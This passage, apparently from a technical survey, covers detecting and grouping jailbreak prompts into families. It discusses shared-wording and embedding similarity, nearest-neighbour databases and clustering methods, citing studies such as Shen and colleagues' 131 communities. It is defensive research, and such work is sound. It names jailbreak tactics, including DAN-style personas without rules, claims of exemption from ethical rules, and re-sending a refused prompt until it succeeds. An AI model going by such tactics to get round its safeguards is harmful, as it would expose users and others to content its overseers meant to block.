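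The choice between the two thresholds made little difference for the researchers. All the redundant questions came from one source and formed ten groups of two to twelve questions. Those groups contain 143 pairs, close to the 155 that reached 0.50, which suggests that few pairs fell between clear repeats and clearly different questions. The researchers also compared the 200 questions with 298 scenarios from another part of the framework, and no pair reached 0.50. Jailbreaks are unlikely to separate so neatly, because users keep editing each other's copies. For example, P3 would match P1 at 0.50 but not at 0.80.

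Jaccard similarity normally counts each n-gram once, so it ignores how often templates like DAN repeat an instruction. Broder describes a variant that numbers the repeats so that each one counts. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, used both forms to find near-copies in a collection of code, requiring a similarity above 0.8 when repeats were ignored and above 0.7 when they were counted. They compared single names and values regardless of order, which may be safe for code, where names are distinctive, but is riskier for prompts made mostly of common words.

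### Where shared wording works

Shared wording works best on pasted templates, which probably make up much of what a provider needs to group. Someone can delete a sentence from a template of several hundred words, add a greeting and replace a few words, and the result will still score far above any unrelated prompt. The method also needs little memory and no language model. At Broder's upper figure of 800 bytes each, the summaries of a million prompts take 0.8 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

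A reviewer can also check a match by eye, using a program that highlights the passages two prompts share. The reviewer can then see whether those passages are the body of a template or a polite phrase at the end. The comparison always gives the same result for the same prompts, so analysts can reproduce it months later. Both properties help when a provider has to justify treating messages from two accounts as copies of one attack.

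### Where it fails

P4 and P5 both score zero against P1 on trigrams, so no threshold can separate the rewritten copy from the unrelated prompt. *Finding Similar Items* states that the method measures shared characters, not similar meaning. Each word replaced with a synonym lowers the similarity, and a thorough user reaches zero without changing how the attack works. Catching such rewrites takes other methods.

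A template translated into another language keeps little of its wording apart from names. If many users paste the translation, the copies match one another but not the original. They then form a large group that is falsely split from the original family and looks like a new one with no known relatives.

**Encoding.** An undecoded Base64 prompt shares no wording with its plain version, and it may be a single "word" with no word trigrams. Character n-grams can still link two encoded copies that begin with the same text, because Base64 encodes identical openings identically. But Base64 encodes text in blocks of three bytes, so one extra letter at the start shifts the blocks and changes everything after it.

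A seven-word prompt contains no eight-word n-gram, which is why Chang and colleagues needed a separate check for exact matches. Slightly longer prompts can produce false matches. If a rule requires more than half of a prompt's tokens to fall within shared 8-grams, one shared 8-gram is enough to match any prompt of up to 15 tokens. "What is the best way to get rid of ants" and "What is the best way to get rid of hiccups" share nine of their ten words but are unrelated. Chang and colleagues report such false matches, in which the test matched a short harmful prompt to a harmless one. Only 16 of the prompts they removed came from outside the set of human-written jailbreak templates, and some of those 16 were false matches.

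Changing one word lowers the similarity score more for a short template than for a long one. Replacing a word in the middle of a 12-word template cuts its trigram similarity from 1.00 to 0.54, while the same change in a 400-word template cuts it only to 0.99. A single threshold for both will split families of short templates or merge families of long ones, so it makes sense to set the threshold by template length.

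**Stock phrases.** Unrelated jailbreaks often share phrases, such as an instruction to stay in character or a request to confirm that the chatbot has understood. These phrases add little to the similarity score of a long template but can make up most of the text in a short one. Broder and colleagues found the same problem in web pages. The most common shingles (runs of consecutive words) were nearly all machine-generated and could make dissimilar pages look alike, so they ignored any shingle that occurred in more than 1,000 documents.

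Applying this rule unchanged to flagged traffic would be a mistake. If 5,000 users paste the same DAN prompt with small edits, its n-grams exceed the limit, and the program discards the text that identifies the largest family. Collapsing exact copies first, as Broder and colleagues did, helps only with users who changed nothing. A safer method would be to count how often each phrase occurs in unflagged conversations, because a phrase that is common there is weak evidence of a prompt's origin. Phrases that are common only in flagged traffic may be part of a template.

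## Matching prompts by meaning with embeddings

Counting shared wording cannot link P4 to P1, but a person reading both can see that a ship's cook and "the sailor in charge of a galley" are the same character. A program can measure this kind of similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers (or vectors) that a model assigns to texts.

### How a model turns a prompt into a vector

A sentence-embedding model splits the prompt into tokens and gives each token a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list several times according to the surrounding tokens, so "cook" in "ship's cook" ends up with different numbers from "cook" in "cook an egg". It combines the token lists into one, often by averaging them. The final list is the same length for every prompt, with 384 numbers for the small model all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and 4,096 for NVIDIA's NV-Embed. The individual numbers usually have no meaning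 by themselves.

An embedding model's training determines which texts it places close together. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) describe two common training objectives in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. One places similar texts close together, and the other places questions close to their answers, which suits search engines. Neither objective involves jailbreak templates, so a general-purpose model places two variants of a template close together only when they resemble each other in other ways.

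### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this score is not a proportion, so 0.8 does not mean that two prompts share 80% of their content.

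Many systems scale every vector to length 1. Ranking by straight-line distance (L2) then gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity. Galinkin and Sablotny tried both measures on jailbreaks and got very poor results from L2, which suggests that their vectors had different lengths.

### Nearest-neighbour search

A program can find the known prompts most similar to a new one by comparing the new prompt's vector with every stored vector. With a million stored vectors of 768 numbers each, this takes 768 million multiplications, or less than a second at a billion a second. Comparing every pair of stored vectors would take about four and a half days at that rate, while edit distance would take sixty years.

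Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster because it skips most of the comparisons. In one common design, the program chooses 1,000 central points and groups each vector with the point closest to it. It then compares a new prompt with the 1,000 points and searches only the ten nearest groups. If the groups are of equal size, this takes 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. Another design links each vector to its close neighbours and follows the links towards the new prompt.

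Both designs can miss a neighbour, such as one filed just across a boundary. If the missed neighbour is a new prompt's only known relative, the result is a false split. Searching more files lowers the risk but takes longer.

A provider that only checks prompts against a list of known jailbreaks may be able to compare each new prompt with the whole list. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, embedded 13,811 unsafe English prompts and scored each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any of them. With 1,024 numbers per vector, comparing one new prompt with all 13,811 takes about 14 million multiplications.

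### Prompts longer than the model can read

Many embedding models read only the beginning of a long text. Of the four models that Galinkin and Sablotny tested, two stop at 512 tokens, one at 4,096 and one at 8,192. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the average for ordinary prompts. In seven of their eleven large communities, the average prompt is longer than 512 tokens. The highest community average is 1,122 tokens, so a 512-token model would read less than half of a prompt of that length. These comparisons are approximate because models split words into tokens differently.

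Truncation can be harmless, or even useful when the request comes at the end of a long template, because the cut removes the request. But two variants that differ only after the limit get identical vectors, and a user who pastes a long article above a template may push the template past the limit.

A program can avoid this by splitting each prompt into overlapping pieces, embedding the pieces separately and comparing the best matches. But a piece containing little more than a stock phrase will match pieces of unrelated jailbreaks. A model with a higher limit avoids the splitting, but it has to summarise the whole prompt in one vector, so changing one sentence in a thousand tokens may hardly move the vector, even if that sentence introduces a new tactic.

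### Topic and genre

An embedding reflects a text's subject, genre and tone as well as the jailbreak method. Shen and colleagues embedded their prompts with all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts in a region that the mapping software labelled "game-player-user-story". The researchers read those ordinary prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a character, as many jailbreaks do. They concluded that this closeness makes it difficult to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts by meaning. A two-dimensional map distorts the distances between 384-dimensional vectors, so the two kinds of prompt may be easier to separate in the full space.

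P4 and P5 show why grouping is difficult. Both ask for role play, so an embedding model should place them closer to P1 than a count of shared trigrams does. P4 would probably score higher than P5 because, like P1, it is set on a ship. But the ship is part of the topic, not the method. If P4 were set on a space station instead, it might lose that advantage, and a harmless story about a ship's cook could score higher than the rewritten jailbreak.

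Removing the request from a prompt before embedding it keeps one source of topic information out of the vector. Another remedy is to embed a description of the prompt's tactic instead of the prompt itself.

### A database of known jailbreaks against a trained classifier

By late 2024, some chatbot filters, such as the open-source Vigil, kept known jailbreaks in a vector database, which is built for nearest-neighbour search. In work from December 2024, Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA compared this approach with classifiers trained on the same kind of embeddings.

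The dataset combined three collections into 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Most of the data came from Shen and colleagues, and the rest from attack-generating software and a public dataset. Training used 80% of the prompts and evaluation used the other 20%. The database method looked up the 1, 3, 5 or 10 nearest stored prompts, counted each jailbreak as positive and each ordinary prompt as negative, and took the average. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

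| Method | F1 score | Ordinary prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snowflake embeddings | 0.83 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Database, nearest prompt, NV-Embed | 0.79 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Database, ten nearest prompts, NV-Embed | 0.75 | 4.1% | 12.6% |

The F1 score combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks. The forest has the higher F1 score because it raises fewer false alarms, but the database misses fewer jailbreaks. Matching against one neighbour also worked better than matching against ten, probably because most jailbreak communities are small. More than 90% of those that Shen and colleagues found have fewer than nine members, so the ten nearest neighbours of a typical member must include prompts from outside its community, which may outvote those from within it.

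Results on other data varied widely. The best forest missed 81% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It reached an F1 of 0.96 on JailbreakHub, but most of its training data came from that same collection, by Shen and colleagues, so the score gives little information about unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The training labels may also contain errors. Galinkin and Sablotny list 15,140 ordinary prompts from this collection, but Shen and colleagues give that number as the total for all their prompts, including jailbreaks.

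The study measured detection rather than grouping. A random forest returns only a verdict, whereas a database also returns the stored prompt that matched. An analyst can compare that prompt with the new one and decide whether they belong together. This is an advantage for grouping that an F1 score does not measure.

### Retraining the model

A provider can also change what an embedding model brings together. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, retrained all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence-embedding model, on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They showed it pairs of prompts. A pair with the same label was positive, and a pair with different labels was negative. Training reduced this quantity:

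loss = log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)])

Here s_p and s_n are the cosine similarities of a positive pair and a negative pair, and the sum runs over every combination of the two in a batch. The constant λ sets how strongly differences between s_n and s_p count. The loss is large when a harmful and a harmless prompt are more similar than two prompts with the same label, so training pushes the two classes apart.

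Qiu and Li then tested a method that trains no further classifier. It represents each class by four to twelve central points, called prototypes, and gives a new prompt the label of the nearest one. Retraining raised this method's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. On two benchmarks that include adversarial prompts, it scored 94.1% and 95.2%, compared with 94.4% and 95.5% for a classifier trained on the same embeddings. It was 1.8 points behind on a third benchmark, made of questions with answers. When they moved detectors from one dataset to another without retraining, the prototypes were more accurate in eight of twelve cases and 1.6 points better on average.

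These results suggest that the choice between nearest-neighbour matching and a classifier matters less than what the embedding model has learned. But the labels Qiu and Li used would work against sorting jailbreaks into families, because they count every pair of harmful prompts as similar. Training for families would instead need positive pairs like P1 and P2, which share a template but not a request, and negative pairs like P1 and P5, which share a request but not a template. Labelling P1 and P4 as a positive pair is harder, because someone first has to know that one is a rewrite of the other.

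### Templated attacks and translations

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends filtering prompts against a vector database and says this misses few variations of known techniques. The tests by Alanova and colleagues support this only for templated attacks. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In English, the AUC was 0.99 on a collection of prompt injections with fairly uniform patterns and about 0.62 on a more varied collection of unsafe prompts. With false alarms limited to about 1%, the filter caught 92% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection and 3% in the second. Many prompts in the varied collection don't follow a jailbreak template, so a list of known attacks had little to match.

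Alanova and colleagues also translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two machine-translation systems and compared them with the same English list. On the templated collection, the filter still caught 79% to 88% under the same limit on false alarms. Embeddings can therefore prevent many of the false splits that translated templates cause.

### Why no threshold is universal

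A threshold that works for one collection of prompts can fail on another. To keep false alarms near 1% in English, Alanova and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.60 on one benchmark and 0.78 or 0.79 on the other three. On one benchmark, even a small drop in the threshold, from 0.79 to 0.725, raised the share of unsafe prompts caught from 27% to 78% and the share of safe prompts flagged from 1.3% to 28%.

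The right threshold also changes as the list of known jailbreaks grows. A prompt's score is its highest similarity to any entry, so adding entries can raise the score but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues went from using a quarter of their list to all of it, at a very low threshold, the share of unsafe English prompts they caught rose from 95% to 98%, but the share of safe prompts they flagged rose from 63% to 80%. A provider that adds jailbreaks to its list every week therefore needs to recheck its threshold regularly.

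A baseline from another dataset can help to interpret a similarity score. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured duplication in AdvBench, a widely used test set of 520 harmful requests. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a set threshold. To judge what counted as a high score, they ran the same check on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

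At a similarity threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the mathematics problems were unique, compared with about 11% of the AdvBench requests. More than 45% of AdvBench requests were near-identical to another entry at 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99. HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, had much less duplication than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its entries were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of a matching sample of mathematics problems.

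The baseline shows that two texts of the same kind don't automatically score 0.85. But GSM8K problems differ in their stories and numbers, while many AdvBench entries are short commands about a few kinds of crime. Some pairs may score 0.85 because they share a subject and a sentence pattern, even though neither is a copy of the other. AdvBench also contains payloads without templates, so the audit measures how often its requests repeat. For grouping jailbreaks, a better baseline would be harmless prompts of similar length and genre, such as ordinary role-play requests from the provider's own traffic.

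### Wording and meaning on the same data

To test a detector fairly, Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used a wording test and an embedding test to check that training and test data did not overlap. Both tests compared each dataset with the others of its class, attack or harmless. The wording test counted prompts that shared at least one run of 13 words with another dataset. The embedding test used all-mpnet-base-v2 and counted prompts whose nearest neighbour in another dataset had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Narendra rejected any dataset in which either test counted more than 5% of the prompts.

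AdvBench had little overlap in wording, but about 15% of its prompts had a close match in meaning, as did about 10% of HarmBench's. Some harmless datasets failed the wording test instead, because they were full of templated instructions. A filter based on only one of the tests would have let some of these datasets through.

The kept datasets show the same difference on a smaller scale. In AART, a set of machine-assisted attack prompts, 4.7% of prompts shared a run of seven words with another attack dataset, but only 0.1% reached a loose similarity of 0.70. In Dolly, a set of harmless requests, 0.5% shared a run of seven words and 3.3% reached 0.70. The AART prompts seem to reuse phrases in requests that differ in meaning, while the Dolly prompts seem to cover the same subjects in different words.

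The AdvBench result is partly due to short requests, since the wording test can't match requests of fewer than 13 words. Narendra's 15% is also compatible with the 89% that Golchin and Wetter's figures imply at the same threshold, because Narendra looked for matches in other datasets, while Golchin and Wetter looked within AdvBench.

### JailbreakHunter

*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of comparison in a tool that helps analysts search chat logs for jailbreaks. The tool starts from 666 jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from public sites. An analyst first filters the logs, for example by keeping conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software flagged a reply. The tool then embeds the remaining conversations and the known jailbreaks with all-mpnet-base-v2 and plots them on a map, where similar texts lie close together.

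When the analyst opens a conversation, the tool shows each user message's highest cosine similarity to a known jailbreak. Selecting a message shows the five most similar jailbreaks, with shared words or passages highlighted.

In the first case study, an AI safety researcher filtered a public collection of a million conversations down to 399 English conversations with GPT-4 in which moderation software had flagged something. One region of the map held 28 conversations, 25 of them with flagged replies, and many began the same way. The nearest known jailbreak also set up a sexual role play, but it shared no long passage with this prompt and used a different strategy. The researcher judged the prompt to be a separate class. An earlier paper had described it, although it was missing from the 666 known jailbreaks.

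The second researcher looked for users who succeeded only after a refusal, and filtered another collection, WildChat, down to 503 conversations. In one group, users told ChatGPT to become a character without rules. The nearest known jailbreaks again shared many keywords with the prompt but no long passage, though this time the researcher thought the prompt might be a new variant of a known jailbreak. The user had sent the same prompt again after the refusal and succeeded, which comparing single messages would not have revealed.

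In both cases, the prompts closely matched in meaning but shared no long passage, and the researchers reached different conclusions after reading them. Neither study included a record of where the prompts came from, so there is no way to check who was right.

Eight of the nine experts who tried the tool agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to find, though two said that the comparison screen required a lot of reading in a small space. Jin and colleagues did not measure how many jailbreaks the tool missed. The tool's first filter usually depends on the moderation software, so a jailbreak whose replies never triggered that software might not appear on the map.

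## Forming families from pairwise similarities

Most methods turn similarity scores into families by building a graph, in which each prompt is a point and a link joins any two prompts whose score reaches a threshold. The link can keep the score as its weight. Different ways of dividing the same graph can produce quite different families.

### Connected components and chaining

The simplest rule treats each connected component of the graph as a family, so two prompts belong together whenever a path of links joins them. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up together, even if A and C have nothing in common. This fault is usually called chaining.

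A single message can merge two families. Suppose a user pastes two unrelated templates of equal length into one message, hoping that one of them will work. The message contains the n-grams of both, so its Jaccard similarity to each is about 0.5. If the linking threshold is slightly below that, the message links to both families and joins them.

Accidental links do the same damage, and large collections have more of them. Two unrelated families of 100 prompts each form 10,000 cross pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 passes the threshold by chance, the two families have a 63% chance of at least one false link. With 300 prompts in each, a false link is almost certain. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medical databases, where a program must work out which records belong to the same patient.

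Chaining is sometimes desirable. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) defines a family as items joined by a chain of resemblance. If users edit one another's copies for months, the first and last versions may share little wording even though each version is a near-copy of the one before. If "family" means common descent, the whole chain belongs in one group. Chaining also makes up for missed comparisons. If hashing skips the pair P1 and P3, a third copy that links to both still puts them in the same group. But a connected component alone doesn't reveal whether its chain consists of real copies or includes an accidental bridge.

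### K-means

K-means works directly on embeddings. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centre points among the embeddings. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters in advance, but the number of families is usually what the analyst wants to find out. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorted harmful requests into 14 clusters to match its 14 existing categories of cyberattack, and took the result as support for those categories. The contents of the clusters may support the categories, but the number of clusters can't, because it was chosen in advance.

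K-means also assigns every prompt to a cluster, so a one-off such as P6 joins the cluster with the nearest centre. *SoK* divided its prompt-injection templates into ten clusters and labelled one cluster of 503 "mixed" because it had no dominant technique. Three others, of 800, 800 and 400 templates, came mainly from the ASB benchmark. Judging by those sizes, ASB is probably the benchmark with 400 requests in each of five templates, and k-means probably merged two pairs of those templates and kept the fifth separate.

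The method works best when each family forms one compact cluster, but jailbreak families may not. *TERM* (2026) plotted a Llama model's internal signals as it processed several kinds of jailbreak. Some kinds formed fairly distinct clusters, while others overlapped with one another or lay close to harmless prompts. The plots show only three dimensions, and *TERM* treats them as qualitative. The model's internal signals also differ from the embeddings used for grouping.

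### HDBSCAN

Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions and leaves isolated prompts ungrouped. HDBSCAN, the most common version, takes four steps.

1. Measure how far each prompt is from its nearest few neighbours. A short distance means a crowded region.
2. Increase the distance between any two prompts to at least the larger of their two neighbour distances. This pushes isolated prompts further from everything else.
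3. Link all the prompts into one tree by the shortest adjusted distances, then remove the longest links first, so that the tree falls into pieces. A piece below a minimum size counts as prompts dropping out, not as a new group.
4. Keep the groups that survive over a wide range of distances. Label the remaining prompts as noise.

A message that combines two templates usually has few close neighbours, so the second step weakens the link it creates between their two families. One-off messages mostly end up classed as noise, which is what an analyst would want.

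The minimum cluster size largely determines what HDBSCAN can find. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which describes an automatic attack generator, set it to 15. It clustered the requests and tactics of successful attacks separately and found 14 groups of requests and nine families of tactics. A more aggressive setting of the generator produced more successful attacks and 24 groups of requests, so the number of groups partly reflects the amount of data. With a minimum of 15, HDBSCAN also could not form a family for a new jailbreak until 15 copies had arrived.

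Leaving out points that are hard to cluster makes the remaining clusters look better separated. On the templates in *SoK*, HDBSCAN scored higher than k-means on the silhouette, which measures how clearly clusters separate. But HDBSCAN formed anywhere from two to 16 clusters and excluded the points it labeled as noise, so *SoK* did not treat the scores as comparable and recommended k-means. HDBSCAN's last step also works on graphs. *Hierarchical Single-Linkage Clustering for Community Detection with Overlaps and Outliers* (2025) applied it with several ways of weighting links and found that none was best throughout.

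### Community detection and modularity

Community detection looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A single accidental link between two dense groups then need not merge them. The usual measure of a grouping is its modularity:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ [w_pq − (d_p × d_q)/2m] × δ(c_p, c_q)

The sum runs over all prompts p and q, counting each pair in both orders. Here w_pq is the weight of the link between p and q, or 0 if they have none, d_p is the total weight of the links at p, and m is the total weight of all links. The factor δ is 1 if p and q are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction (d_p × d_q)/2m is the expected weight between p and q if the links were shuffled at random while each prompt kept its total link weight. Modularity therefore measures how much more link weight falls inside the groups than would be expected by chance.

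A shorter formula gives the same value and is easier to calculate by hand. It is the sum over all groups of W/m − (D/2m)², where W is the weight of the links inside a group and D is the sum of its members' d values. One group containing everything scores 0, and the maximum is just under 1.

*Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* (2025), which groups malware samples this way, notes that finding the grouping with the highest modularity is computationally hard. So programs approximate it, often with the Louvain algorithm, which researchers at the University of Louvain published in 2008.

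1. Put every prompt in a group of its own.
2. Take the prompts one at a time. Move each into the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, or leave it where it is if no move helps. Go round again until nothing moves.
3. Shrink each group to a single point, adding up the links between groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until modularity stops rising.

Louvain visits prompts in random order, so two runs can group them differently. Lauren and colleagues ran it five times on patient records and found that 98.7% of clusters stayed the same. They recommend fixing the random seed. Louvain can also produce a group whose members are poorly connected or even disconnected. A later algorithm, Leiden, adds a step that corrects this.

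Lauren and colleagues compared eleven algorithms on three simulated datasets and 6.9 million real HIV laboratory records from South Africa. Leiden, a community detection algorithm, performed best on all four datasets. It cut the error rate by 37% compared with connected components on the real records and by 66% on one simulated set. Most of the gain came from reuniting records that connected components had split. A fixed threshold discards every link below it, whereas community detection can keep a moderately strong link inside a dense group. Lauren and colleagues also removed very weak links beforehand and afterwards merged any groups joined by a very strong link. The merging rule would suit jailbreaks, since two exact copies of a template should never end up in different families.

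These results may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. A patient record belongs to one person, and Lauren and colleagues tuned their settings on records whose patients they already knew. A chatbot provider rarely has prompts already labeled by family.

### Two methods on the six sample prompts

Connected components and Louvain produce the same groups from the earlier trigram scores with requests removed. At a threshold of 0.3, both group P1, P2 and P3 together and leave P4, P5 and P6 ungrouped. At 0.5, both also leave P3 ungrouped.

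Comparing meaning can make them disagree. The scores below are invented, but an embedding model could plausibly produce them.

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 1.0 |
| P3 with P1 or P2 | 0.9 |
| P4 with P1, P2 or P3 | 0.7 |
| P4 and P5 | 0.6 |
| P5 with P1, P2 or P3 | 0.5 |
| P6 with any other | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.55, P5 is linked only to P4. Taking connected components still chains P5 to P1, P2 and P3 through P4, so P1 to P5 form one group and P6 is alone.

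Louvain starts with P1, which joins P2, and then P3 joins them. Joining these three Captain prompts would raise modularity by 0.038 for P4, while joining P5 would raise it by 0.082. P4 therefore joins P5, even though its three links to the Captain prompts are stronger. Modularity subtracts the link weight expected by chance, which is higher for prompts with many links. The Captain prompts have many links, so more is subtracted for them than for P5, which has only one. No move in the next round raises modularity, so the algorithm stops.

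| Grouping | Modularity | Sense of family it fits |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 / P6 (connected components) | 0 | Same tactic |
| P1, P2, P3 / P4, P5 / P6 (Louvain) | 0.038 | None |
| P1, P2, P3, P4 / P5 / P6 | −0.006 | Same descent |

The grouping with the highest modularity puts a rewritten copy in the same group as an unrelated prompt, and the grouping by descent has the lowest modularity. The constant Potts model is an alternative to modularity that adds up the link weight inside each group and subtracts a fixed amount, γ, for every pair of prompts in the group. For any γ between 0.15 and 0.7, it puts P4 with the Captain prompts and P5 alone. This works here because the invented similarity scores place P4 closer to P1 than to P5, and scores from a real model might not.

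### The 131 communities

Shen and colleagues used Louvain to group 1,405 jailbreaks that people shared online from December 2022 to December 2023. They chose a threshold of 0.5 after examining the distribution of edit-distance scores across all pairs. This threshold kept about 4,500 links, or 0.457% of those possible, an average of six or seven per prompt. They then compared four algorithms by modularity.

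| Algorithm | How it forms groups | Modularity | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain | Moves single prompts, then whole groups | 0.851 | 131 |
| Label propagation | Gives each prompt the most common label among its neighbours, repeatedly | 0.845 | 140 |
| Greedy modularity | Keeps merging the two groups whose merger helps modularity most | 0.843 | 130 |
| Girvan–Newman | Keeps removing the link that lies on the most shortest paths | 0.803 | 127 |

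The paper uses the Louvain algorithm for its modularity. Of the 131 communities it found, 90.84% held fewer than nine prompts. That is 119 communities, which leaves 12 with nine or more, but the paper describes only 11.

Shen and colleagues named the 11 communities by hand. For each one, they listed the ten most distinctive keywords and found the prompt closest to all the others in the graph, then read the prompts and chose a name: Basic, Advanced, Start Prompt, Guidelines, Toxic, Opposite, Virtualization, Exception, Anarchy, Narrative or Fictional. Basic contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Opposite prompts set up two characters, the second of which contradicts the first. Exception prompts claim that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules, and Toxic prompts instruct the model to swear in every sentence. The algorithm grouped prompts by wording, but most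 of the names describe a tactic, so a reader could easily mistake the communities for a list of tactics.

The communities also differ in how closely their members are linked. Average closeness, which is highest when every prompt links directly to every other, ranges from 0.463 to 0.975. If the measure counts each link as one step, as it usually does, two prompts in the loosest community are typically about two steps apart, so many of its members are connected only through a third prompt.

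### What a modularity of 0.851 does not show

High modularity does not show that the groups are correct. If a graph splits into seven separate pieces with equal link weight, treating each piece as a group gives a modularity of 1 − 1/7, or 0.857, whatever the prompts contain. A threshold that discards more than 99.5% of all pairs will break most collections into pieces, so much of the 0.851 modularity may come from the threshold. Modularity would also be just as high if the links came from something other than copying, such as a stock format.

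Choosing an algorithm by modularity also favours Louvain and the greedy method, which are built to maximise it. Label propagation does not use modularity, yet its score was within 0.006 of Louvain's. All four algorithms found similar numbers of groups, but the groups could still contain different prompts.

Modularity is particularly unreliable for small groups in a large graph, a problem known as the resolution limit. Merging two groups joined by one link raises modularity whenever the product of their D values is less than 2m. In a graph of about 4,500 links of equal weight, 2m is about 9,000. If two groups of ten prompts are each fully linked internally and joined by a single link, each has a D of 91, and the product is 8,281. Merging them therefore raises modularity, even if the link between them is accidental. Most of the communities that Shen and colleagues found have fewer than ten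 prompts, so for them Louvain gives little more protection against chaining than connected components do.

Lauren and colleagues note that Louvain partly avoids this limit because it first moves prompts one at a time, though it can still merge the groups in a later round. The constant Potts model does not have this limit because its score for a group doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph. Testing whether the groups are correct requires prompts whose family is already known.

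### The relabelling of the collection

Shen and colleagues relied mostly on labels from sites and their users to identify jailbreaks. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site, they counted any prompt tagged "jailbreak". As a check, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

Piet and colleagues needed a stricter definition because they were studying universal jailbreaks. They started with 3,219 records from the collection and removed duplicates, which left 2,674 prompts to clean. A filter of keywords and text patterns removed the 1,036 single-purpose role plays, all from FlowGPT. They then searched for phrases typical of universal jailbreaks, which matched another 318 prompts, and confirmed 223 of these by reading them. They sorted the remaining 1,320 by hand into six categories, including harmful requests without a jailbreak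 and instructions for using a prompt. In all, they set aside 1,736 of the 2,674 prompts, or 65%.

These figures can't simply be subtracted from the 1,405. Shen and colleagues list only 405 jailbreaks from FlowGPT, while Piet and colleagues removed 1,036, so the two teams evidently counted different sets of records. The keyword filter may also have removed some universal jailbreaks by mistake.

Still, the relabelling changes how to read the 131 communities. A community of near-copies of a role-play story can be a valid text family, but it isn't evidence of a reusable attack, and the 131 probably include many whose prompts no one could reuse with another request. Exception and Narrative are the most doubtful of the large communities, because both appear only on FlowGPT. They were also the last two to appear, and judging by the dates, one of them is the loosest community, whose keywords include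 "user", "char" and "explicit". Rerunning the grouping on only the confirmed universal jailbreaks would show how many communities remain.

### Checking borderline pairs before merging

A program can reduce false links by having a language model check doubtful pairs before merging anything. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (Abed, Lukic et al., 2025) used this method to remove repeated problems from a large set of programming exercises.

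They embedded each exercise with a small sentence-embedding model and used approximate nearest-neighbour search to find pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Some of those pairs were different problems, such as two sorting tasks with different constraints, so they used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to check whether the two exercises in each pair were functionally identical. They then merged the confirmed pairs into groups with union-find and kept one exercise from each group. In union-find, every item points, directly or through others, to one member that represents its group, so merging two groups means redirecting one pointer.

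For jailbreaks, the question to the model would depend on the sense of family. It could be "Is one of these an edited copy of the other?" for descent, or "Do these use the same method?" for tactics. For P4 and P5, a model has no more evidence of descent than a human reader does. The model also needs an instruction not to answer the prompts, as with payload extraction.

The model has few pairs to check when few pass the first threshold. Checking every link in the graph of Shen and colleagues would take about 4,500 questions, while checking every pair would take nearly a million. But pairs below the threshold never reach the model. With a cutoff of 0.90, it would not check P1 and P4, which have an invented score of 0.7. A provider could merge pairs above a high threshold automatically, send those in a middle band to the model, and ignore the rest.

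Checking pairs does not remove chaining either. If the model confirms that A matches B and B matches C, union-find puts A and C together without comparing them. One wrong confirmation can therefore merge two families. If the model wrongly confirms 1% of unrelated pairs, two families with 50 doubtful pairs between them have a 39% chance of merging. Requiring several confirmed links before two large groups merge would lower that risk considerably. A person could also review such mergers by viewing the two prompts side by side, as in the tool that Jin and colleagues built for finding jailbreaks in chat logs.

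### Adding new prompts

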